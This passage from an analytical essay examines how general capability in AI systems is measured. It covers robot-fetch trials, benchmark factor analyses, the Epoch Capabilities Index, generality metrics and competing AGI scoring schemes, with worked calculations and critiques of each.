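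Ten months later a newer model could do most of this alone. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, report on three trials of Claude Opus 4.7 in which a researcher only plugged in the laptop, gave the first instruction and approved each step. For the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the total times were:

| | Time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
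| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

But Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It could write a program that moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly towards home, but the program controlled the ball poorly. People with a hand-held controller could fetch the ball after some practice. They saw it drift off course, worked out what their last push had done, and corrected the next one.

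The prediction was about half right by mid-2026. A general model could write code to connect to an unfamiliar robot, read its sensors and detect a ball, and do it much faster than beginners could. It still fell short on moving a ball under control, as in dribbling, which is one of the first things on Richardson's list. The experiment was also easier than football, because the manufacturer had already taught the robot to walk and there were no opponents or teammates. However, a researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could do the same with more time and better supporting software. They are employees of the company and hardly neutral, but their results give this view some support.

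Project Fetch also says that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and that they improved at it because they got better in general. If this is true, Project Fetch is better evidence of general capability than the RoboCup final, even though the football was far more impressive to watch. Tsinghua's researchers have worked on robot football since 2004, and their robots' skill at it is what anyone would expect from that effort.

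### How much a win is worth

These cases suggest that the value of a win as evidence depends on how the system came to win. This is because, in probability theory, a win is evidence of broad ability only to the extent that systems with broad ability are more likely to win than systems without it.

Suppose we think a system has a 10% chance of being broadly capable, so the odds are 1 to 9. It then wins at a game its makers never prepared it for. If 40% of broadly capable systems would win without preparation, but only 2% of other systems would, a broadly capable system is 20 times as likely to win. The odds become 20 to 9, or a probability of about 69%. Now suppose its makers had instead spent years building it for this one game. Perhaps 50% of broadly capable systems would win after such preparation, and 40% of other systems. A broadly capable system is then only 1.25 times as likely to win,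 so the probability rises from 10% to about 12%.

In 1958, skill at chess seemed to be good evidence of broad abilities, because the only strong players anyone had seen were people. Newell and his colleagues therefore had little reason to think a champion without those abilities was likely. Deep Blue later showed that engineers could build one.

Likewise, a loss tells us little about a model's ability if a capable model would often lose because the software can't read its moves. A loss tells us more when the model understood the task, had the tools it needed and still chose badly, as Opus 4.7 did with the beach ball.

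Some people suspect that this rule is an excuse for never admitting that a machine is intelligent. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, such as playing good draughts, critics said it wasn't thinking. Schaul and colleagues likewise list chess, arithmetic and theorem proving among the signs of intelligence that people stopped using once machines did better. Chollet answers that the critics were right about chess programs, because the intelligence lay in the researchers who wrote them.

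His answer is convincing for Deep Blue, but someone could give the same answer after every success, because people build every machine. Critics who use it should also count a win when a system's makers didn't prepare it for the task or help it during the attempt, even if the critics find its methods strange. It would help if critics said before the test which kinds of preparation would make them discount a win.

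The rule is harder to apply to current models than to Deep Blue. IBM's engineers published how they tuned their machine, and DeepMind published AlphaZero's training method. Companies now rarely say in detail what they trained a language model on, so outsiders often can't tell how much training it had on a task before the test, as with Astra and the ARC-AGI-3 games.

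## Whether AI systems that score well on one test score well on others

Psychologists found g by giving many people the same set of mental tests. Researchers have begun to do the same with AI models, using benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models) as the tests. If the models that score highest in mathematics also tend to score highest in programming and medicine, a model's high score on one benchmark is evidence that it will do well on others.

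### Twelve tests and 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took their data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and publish scores. In March 2024 they found results for 3,862 language models. Many were slightly altered copies of one another, so Ilić and Gignac removed the near-duplicates, which left 591 models. They chose 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

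All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. A common factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower groups of abilities as well, but the scores supported only one, which combined reading with specialised knowledge.

The tests themselves explain much of why models' scores correlate more strongly than people's. Long tests give steadier scores than short ones, and steadier scores correlate more strongly. Models don't get tired, so some of these tests had thousands of questions. Among the six shortest, the average correlation was 0.63. The battery also had no spatial tests, and people's scores on purely verbal tests correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in general. After adjustments for test length and the lack of spatial tests, models' scores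 correlate only slightly more strongly than people's do.

Nine of the twelve tests also came from one benchmark, MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. A model that handles that format poorly will do badly on all nine, even if it can answer questions about history or medicine in another format.

Ilić and Gignac called the factor they found "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, although other writers have since reported that they found achievement. An intelligence test should consist of unfamiliar problems, but a language model may have been trained on thousands of similar questions, so a high score may reflect only what it has learned. Gignac and Szodorai had already made this argument in *Defining Intelligence* (2024), which concludes that current systems show achievement or expertise.

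Gignac and Szodorai also define AGI unusually, as the variance that AI systems' scores share across a diverse range of tasks. A group of weak models could therefore exhibit AGI, as long as the same ones did better on every task. A single machine could not exhibit it, even if it could do any job, because correlations can only be calculated across multiple systems.

### Whether the common factor is weakening

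*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looks at how the common factor has changed as models improved. Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of his table is empty, because early models have no scores on the newer tests and developers stopped reporting scores on the older ones. He says that 42% of the cells are filled, although the 246 scores he counts would fill 45% of the 546 cells.

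Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks:

- MMLU
- GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems in words
- MATH, which consists of competition mathematics
- HumanEval, in which the model writes short programs
- GPQA Diamond, which consists of very difficult science questions.

The first principal component took 90% of the variance. Another way to express this is the effective number of dimensions, which is 1 if a single component captures everything and 5 if all five components matter equally. To calculate it, square the sum of the components' variances and divide by the sum of their squares. Krakauer's five variances give

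(4.50 + 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.03)² / (4.50² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03²) ≈ 1.24

A single ranking of these 19 models loses very little of what the five tests measured. Krakauer says that the number rises from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models are added to the sample. That can't be right for the full set of 19, because a first component that explains 90% of the variance always gives a value between 1.22 and 1.24.

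His claim about a fall comes from dividing the models into four periods. He dropped GPQA Diamond here, which left four benchmarks and 22 models:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

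Krakauer thinks that until early 2024 companies all followed the same recipe of building larger networks and training them on more data, so their models differed mainly in how far each company had taken it. He thinks they then began to specialise, and some built reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for eight models to 64% for four. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so even random scores on four tests would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the 64%. Krakauer acknowledges that he has too few models in the last period to test his result, and he calls it descriptive.

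The two middle periods are a better comparison. Krakauer shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times to see what unrelated scores would produce. With seven models, the first component explained more than 64% of the variance in only one shuffle in twenty, so the 80% for mid-2024 is good evidence of a common factor. The fall from 92% to 80% is much less certain, because a correlation of 0.73 among seven models is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.96.

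Range restriction could also produce a fall of this size. Between the two periods, the average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%, and models approaching full marks have less room to differ. If the spread of scores on one test halves, a correlation of 0.90 drops to about 0.72 even if the abilities are as closely related as before. Krakauer knows that a benchmark stops being informative when most models score above 90%, but he attributes the fall to real differences in how companies built their models. Testing the later models on harder benchmarks would help settle this.

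### Trade-offs that the method creates

Krakauer next removed the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that general improvement had been hiding trade-offs, such as one between knowledge and programming.

As with the footballers' scores, subtracting each test-taker's overall level from their scores on five tests leaves correlations of about −0.25 between the remaining scores, even if no trade-off exists. Krakauer's first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so it is close to a plain average, and his correlation of −0.24 is almost exactly what the subtraction alone would produce.

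Some pairs of tests have correlations too far from −0.25 for this to explain. The remaining scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.59, those on GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, and those on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. This suggests two loose groups of tests, one of difficult reasoning problems and one of routine step-by-step work. But it doesn't show that a company has to make a model worse at one kind to improve it at the other.

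### Combining benchmarks into one score

Benchmarks go out of date quickly, which makes it difficult to compare an old model with a new one. To address this, the research organisation Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a common scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

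The method assumes that each model has a single capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and scores rise more quickly around that point if the slope is steeper. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 should score 31% and GPT-5 79%. On an easier one with a difficulty of 0 and the same slope, they should score 96% and 99.5%, so that benchmark would hardly separate them.

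A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Suppose an old model took tests A and B, and a new one took B and C. Their scores on B show how far apart the two models are in capability, which helps to estimate how much harder C is than A. With enough overlaps, the method can compare models that have no test in common. Epoch AI then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

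Only the order and relative spacing of the scores mean anything, and the spacing depends partly on the choice of curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ for this reason. A gain of 15 IQ points needn't be the same increase in intelligence at 85 as at 115.

The index's method assumes that models have a single capability, so the index can't show that they do. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is "of course not the case" and that they chose it for simplicity. They can still check how well one number per model reproduces the scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variance on average, and for those with more than 25 they explained 71%.

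A harder test of benchmark scores is whether they predict a different kind of measure. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates, which combine scores from different benchmarks, explained 85% of the variance in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%, so the combined score usually predicted time horizons better than a single benchmark did. Both figures are higher because they include models from different years, and newer models have longer horizons and better scores on nearly everything.

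### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how much variation in benchmark scores remains after the first principal component. The analysis covers benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and it fills in each missing score with an estimate from the five most similar models. The first component captured about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it.

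Half is a lot less than Krakauer's 90%. With many tests, the first component's share is close to the average correlation between them, so these benchmarks probably correlate at just under 0.5 on average, about the same as human mental tests. Epoch AI's selection is much more varied than Krakauer's five tests, and includes operating a computer, understanding videos and playing Factorio, a game about building factories. It also leaves out the oldest benchmarks, on which early models did badly and later ones did well.

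The second component was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at tasks that require many steps, such as office work on a computer, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

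Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. A customer choosing a model for programming would therefore miss useful information by looking only at the overall index. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

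### Why the scores rise together

The simplest explanation of the common factor is that newer models are better at everything, in which case the correlations may reflect only that AI has improved. Krakauer tested this by estimating the score that a model's release date would predict on each benchmark and subtracting it from the actual score. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. But the remaining differences still correlated at 0.71 on average, down from 0.82 for the original scores, and their first component accounted for 77% of their variance. A model that beats the prediction for its release date on one benchmark therefore tends to do so on others. Ilić and Gignac's data also suggest that release date doesn't fully explain the correlations, since about half of the models in their larger sample were less than five months old.

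Models from the same month can still differ enormously in size. As Alexander's argument predicts, Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) correlated at 0.54 with its general ability, with the steepest gains up to about 10 billion parameters.

Size alone leaves most of the correlation unexplained, however. A typical test in this study had a loading of 0.81 on the common factor, so two such tests should correlate at 0.81² ≈ 0.656. If size affects the tests only through that factor, each test should correlate with size at 0.81 × 0.54 ≈ 0.437, and the square of this is 0.191. Among models of equal size, the two tests would then still correlate at

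(0.656 − 0.191) / (1 − 0.191) ≈ 0.57

The amount of computation used in training could explain more than a model's size does. It depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and Ilić and Gignac didn't have that information for enough models. A small model trained on a huge amount of text may have used more computation than a large one trained on little.

Shared training data is harder to assess. Krakauer notes that all these models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If one developer gathers a larger or cleaner collection, its model may improve at law, history and programming because the collection contains more of each. The AI model's score in each subject would then come from different pages and not from a general ability, which is how Thomson's model explains such scores. Researchers could test this by removing all the legal text from a model's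 training data and seeing whether it got worse at programming. None of these factor analyses includes such an experiment.

Finally, developers may be working towards the same benchmarks. Suppose three companies have budgets of 3, 6 and 9, and each divides its budget equally between programming, mathematics and writing. If every unit of money buys one point and progress in one subject does nothing for the others, the scores will be:

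| | Programming | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Company B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Company C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The correlations between test scores are all 1, and a single component accounts for all the variation in them, although no skill has helped any other. All three models will score zero on a test of translating poetry, because no company paid to train them on it.

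Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why models that score well on one benchmark also score well on others. In the "contingent" view, the abilities improve together only as long as developers spend money on all of them. In the "deep" view, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. Both would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes Anthropic's Claude models as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and the models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data better evidence. Early language models are evidence against the contingent view, because they learned by predicting the next word of ordinary web text and overtook specialised programs on many language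 tasks.

The obvious test is to give models an unusual task that nobody has prepared them for and see whether those with the highest general scores do best. But as Epoch AI points out, outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the leading models fail, which makes the published selection misleading. Claude's improvement at programming a robot dog, which Anthropic says it made no concerted effort to bring about, is some evidence for the deep view. However, this result covers only one company's models, and the task was largely writing code, which they were already very good at.

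Several of these explanations are probably true at once. Release date clearly inflates the correlations, and model size explains part of what is left. Nobody has separated the effect of a shared ability from the effect of developers spending money on many skills. That distinction matters much more for predicting how a model will do at a job no developer has in mind than for choosing one to write ordinary business software, since developers are paying for that skill anyway.

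### Systems that never took the tests

All the systems tested in these studies are language models or similar models that also accept images. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index fall into five groups: programming, mathematics, multi-step tasks, knowledge and writing. A self-driving car, AlphaZero and a football robot can't attempt most of these benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four scores before it rates a model, so the index excludes these systems. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get a low rating despite being very capable in their own field.

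Adding such systems could turn the correlations negative, as GPT-4 and the trained monkey did in the football test with a written part. Neither the positive nor the negative result would be correct for AI as a whole, because there is no natural population of AI systems to sample, as there is of people. Developers decide which systems exist, and researchers decide which to count.

The common factor therefore supports Alexander on ranking GPT-2 below GPT-4. It also supports Richardson, because these data give no meaning to the question of whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

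*Triangulating LLM Progress* (2025) compares language models' scores on tests of separate mental skills with their results on question-answering benchmarks and in interactive games. Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both, but working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with the games. The models were all fairly small, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and a correlation can fail to reach significance because the sample is small. Still, the result suggests that exam questions alone could miss skills that a model needs for interactions with others over many turns.

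The choice of tests can change how many factors a study finds. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single factor with a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues, who found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes such conflicts to studies that don't meet the conditions for factor analysis, such as having tests that cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests like that for people, and nobody knows whether the same tests would suit machines.

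### How often rankings disagree

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

If scores are roughly bell-shaped, these figures show how often two benchmarks would agree about which of two models is better:

| | Correlation between rankings | Chance of agreeing about a pair |
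|---|---|---|
| Same category | 0.79 | 80% |
| All benchmarks | 0.73 | 77% |
| Different categories | 0.68 | 75% |

So two benchmarks rank nearly one in four pairs of models in opposite orders. Most of these pairs will be models with similar scores, which are the ones buyers usually want to compare. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks with scores from many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. For two leading models released in the same month, the rankings probably match less often than the table suggests.

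Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) show in *On the Measure of a Model* that models with higher scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles did not always score higher on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The models' order changed again on tests of answering science questions, picking out names and other details from a text, and programming. Dhar and colleagues conclude that supposed intelligence tests are a poor guide to practical performance.

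The charts show that ARC shouldn't be the only guide, but they give no correlations, so it is hard to tell how poor a guide ARC is. Even with a correlation of 0.7, many systems would change rank from one test to the other. LMArena is also an odd standard, since voters may prefer an answer for its tone or length.

Dhar and colleagues want researchers to measure how broadly a system performs instead of looking for intelligence. They imagine three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports, and it does well at each. The second trains a robot only on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and fails because the sports make incompatible demands.

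The story illustrates their view but doesn't support it, because they decided how each robot would do. Evidence is needed to show whether one hidden quality helps in several sports, and the evidence from decathletes partly supports the idea. Their definition also lets the hidden quality be a list of numbers, so a list of three, one for each sport, could describe any robot's results perfectly.

### Measuring one system alone

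A common factor describes a group of systems, so it can't show whether a particular system is a generalist. Dhar and colleagues therefore use a measure that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed in *Scientific Reports* in 2021. It requires only one system's results and the difficulty of each task.

For example, take a large set of puzzles with difficulties from 0 to 10, and plot the share that a system solves at each level. The measure treats capability and generality as separate quantities:

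- Capability is the area under the curve. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has a capability of 5.
- Spread shows how far the successes depart from that pattern of solving everything up to some level and nothing above it. It is √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of the solved puzzles − capability)).
- Generality is 1 divided by the spread.

In the system that solves everything up to 5, the solved puzzles have an average difficulty of 2.5. The spread is √(5 × (5 − 5)) = 0, so generality is infinite. Here are four systems with the same capability:

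| What the system solves | Average difficulty solved | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Everything up to 4, then half up to 6 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the puzzles at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing up to 5, then everything | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

If each level has the same number of puzzles, all four solve 50% of the set, so an average score wouldn't distinguish them. If half of the puzzles at each level are about chess, the third could be a specialist that solves every chess puzzle and no others. Its generality is low because it fails easy puzzles that aren't about chess.

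This method worked as intended on a test in which people and programs had to continue or complete series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet solved some difficult series built on such steps but missed simple series with other patterns. They had high capability but were less general than most people. In another test, 496 people solved visual mazes. No factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general. So a person can be a generalist even when the group has no strong common factor.

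Under this measure, a system can also be general without being very capable. An assistant that can do every easy task and no hard ones would have high generality. The measure fits ordinary usage better than Gignac and Szodorai's definition does, because it describes the assistant itself.

Which AI system ranks as most capable or most general depends on how difficulty is measured. The researchers compared 419 programs for identifying the species of 150 irises, using two reasonable measures of how hard each flower was to classify. Under the first, the most capable program was a neural network and the most general was a kind of decision tree. Under the second, different programs ranked first on both capability and generality. Reasonable scales could presumably also differ on whether crossing a busy road is harder than integrating a function.

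Rating tasks by how hard they are for humans would class many AI systems as specialists, because different tasks are hard for them. Rating tasks by the success rates of other machines would require a population of machines for comparison, which the measure was supposed to avoid. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to derive difficulty from the task itself, for example from the number of items that someone has to remember. That works within one kind of task, but nobody has such a scale that covers law, driving and football.

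Dhar and colleagues also changed the formula for spread. They measure how widely the difficulties of the solved tasks scatter around their average. By that formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 10 has more spread than one that solves every task up to difficulty 5, so it counts as less general even though it can do everything the other can. The 2021 version gives both systems a spread of zero.

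## Judging how close a system is to general capability

Judging how close a system is to general capability requires combining its scores on many tests, and the method of combining them can greatly change the result. Suppose two systems are tested on five abilities, each marked out of 100. The first scores 80 on all five, while the second scores 100 on four and 0 on the fifth. Both average 80, but if each system is judged by its lowest score, the first gets 80 and the second gets 0.

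| Rule | All-rounder | Lopsided system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add the scores and divide by five) | 80 | 80 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the fifth root) | 80 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 80 | 0 |
| Middle score | 80 | 100 |

A strength can make up for a weakness in an arithmetic mean, but a single zero makes a geometric mean zero because the scores are multiplied together. A football team with ten superb outfield players and no goalkeeper has a high average, but it will concede from nearly every shot on target.

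Which rule is best depends on how many abilities a typical job needs. Suppose a score of 80 means that a system does its part of a job properly 80% of the time, that its failures are independent, and that each job needs a random selection of the five abilities. The systems would then succeed this often:

| Abilities the job needs | All-rounder | Lopsided system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% |
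| 3 | 51% | 40% |
| 4 | 41% | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 0% |

If every job needs only one ability, the two systems are equal, as their arithmetic means indicate. Only the all-rounder can do a job that needs all five abilities, although it will fail two times out of three. The lopsided system never fails at the jobs it can do, so an employer with plenty of those jobs should prefer it.

The percentages in the table are also arithmetic means, but they average over jobs rather than abilities. Dhar and colleagues likewise define generality as a model's expected performance on a task drawn at random from some environment. Averaging over jobs avoids the goalkeeper problem, but it requires a list of jobs and their frequencies. Most attempts to measure progress towards AGI start from a list of abilities instead.

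### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Its ten broad abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of factor analysis. Each of the ten is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 is an AGI.

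| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each broad ability is made up of narrower ones that are marked separately. GPT-5's 7 for reasoning came from full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people believe, and half marks for finding a rule from examples. It got no marks for adaptation, which here means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt.

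These figures are old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the score's website. A newer model such as GPT-6 Astra, which learned the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them, would probably get some marks for adaptation.

Borrowing the list from psychology makes it hard to adjust after the fact. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI, gives this definition credit because nobody can drop the abilities a system fails without openly revising it. The paper adds that although the theory was developed independently of AI, AI researchers later chose the tests and weights.

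Tests designed for people can also give misleading results when machines take them. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines, written as a student project, that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It succeeded because most of the questions came in a few standard formats. A program would need many more such tricks to cover the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues propose testing, and they also advise evaluators to rephrase questions and try similar ones. But they leave the marking to each evaluator's judgement, so two people could give the same model different scores.

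"A Definition of AGI" warns against "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model that can't store new memories may reread a company's entire codebase at the start of every session. According to the paper, this is expensive and won't work for tasks that build on weeks of experience. These limits may not matter to a user whose task takes an afternoon.

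They themselves object to the total because a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and be crippled by a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for a similar reason. A system that scores 90% on speed earns 9 points, which would offset most of the 10 it loses by remembering nothing. Reynolds doubts that such a system could count as generally intelligent.

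### How much a zero should cost

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculates the same profiles with stricter rules. The formula for combining *n* scores is

((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

where *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's preferred measure is the average result for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. He used an early version of the profiles, in which GPT-5 had 58%:

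| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| *p* = 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would normally make its geometric mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used 1% of full marks instead, the geometric mean would have been 39%, and the average would have been about 36% rather than 24%. A few memory tests can't distinguish a millionth of human ability from a hundredth, so the 24% depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

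Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage but is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 58% to 61%, while its true geometric mean would rise from 0% to 55%. The larger increase is reasonable if the lack of memory was ruining nearly everything the system tried to do, but the arithmetic mean better reflects the system's overall capability if few tasks need that kind of memory.

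Fourati defends the stricter measure by comparing its scores with benchmark results. It gives GPT-5 24%, which is closer than the looser measure's 58% to the model's 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2. It gives GPT-4 7%, close to that model's 6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark. But the comparison covers only two models, each on a different benchmark, and easier benchmarks would have matched the higher figures.

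Under strict rules, the result also depends on how finely we divide the abilities. GPT-5 gets 70% for reasoning if we add up the marks for the parts of that ability, but Fourati calculates 19% from a weighted geometric mean of the same parts, because one of them is zero. The same problem can affect people. Someone who is completely deaf might get zero for auditory processing, and their geometric mean across the ten abilities would then be zero, however well they did on the other nine. That score would badly misrepresent their intelligence, although it might correctly predict that they couldn't do a task that depends on hearing, such as tuning a piano by ear.

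*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an even stricter rule. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning and memory, and takes a system's worst result in each. The system reaches a given level only if that result passes a threshold in every family. This guards against systems that do well only on convenient tests, but it also means that adding a test can lower the level of a system that hasn't changed, and can never raise it.

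### Levels and percentiles

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rate how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a "Competent" system as performing at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo reached the Virtuoso level, but only in a narrow domain. General systems from around 2024 were only "Emerging AGI" on this scale, the level below Competent.

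The ratings depend heavily on how "most" is interpreted. Suppose that the scores in the first example are percentiles, that 100 means better than every skilled adult, and that each ability covers a fifth of all tasks. The all-rounder is then Competent. The lopsided system is Superhuman on four-fifths of tasks, so a literal reading puts it three levels higher, even though it can't do the remaining fifth at all. The framework includes learning new skills among the things a general system should do, which might rule out a system that scored zero for learning. It is less clear how the framework would rate a system that scored zero for a different ability.

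Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the levels for treating generality as all or nothing, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). They proposed five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

DeepMind's own follow-up abandons the single grade. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties:

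- perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning
- generation, which means producing speech, text or movement
- metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back a response
- problem solving and social cognition, which each combine several of the others.

One proposal would test a system on each of ten cognitive faculties, using private tests also given to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The system's profile would show its percentile among those adults for each faculty. The only profiles published so far are for imaginary systems, because good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to write such tests in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

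Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would match the abilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median in all ten. If people's scores on the ten faculties are bell-shaped and every pair correlates at 0.5, only one adult in 11 would be. The same share would be below the median in all ten, so a system just above every median would outperform only about one adult in 11 in every faculty. If the faculties were uncorrelated, both figures would be one in 1,024.

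The two groups behind the sets of ten abilities also disagree about tools. Burnell and colleagues want to test a system together with its built-in tools, since people will use it that way. They admit that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator, and that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues would count the search tool as a contortion. A chatbot with a good search engine could get a high mark for recall from Burnell's group and a low one from Hendrycks's, without either group making a mistake.

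### Matching abilities to tasks

To judge whether a system can do its payroll, a firm needs to know whether the system has enough of each ability that payroll requires, not its overall score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tries to answer questions like this by placing tasks and systems on the same 18 scales.

The scales start at 0 and have no upper limit. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for how unusual and how long a question is. For example, if Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box, working out where Sally will look for it might need level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

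Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, based on written descriptions of each level. They then gave the questions to 15 language models. They estimated each model's level on a scale from how its success fell as questions demanded more of the ability that scale measures.

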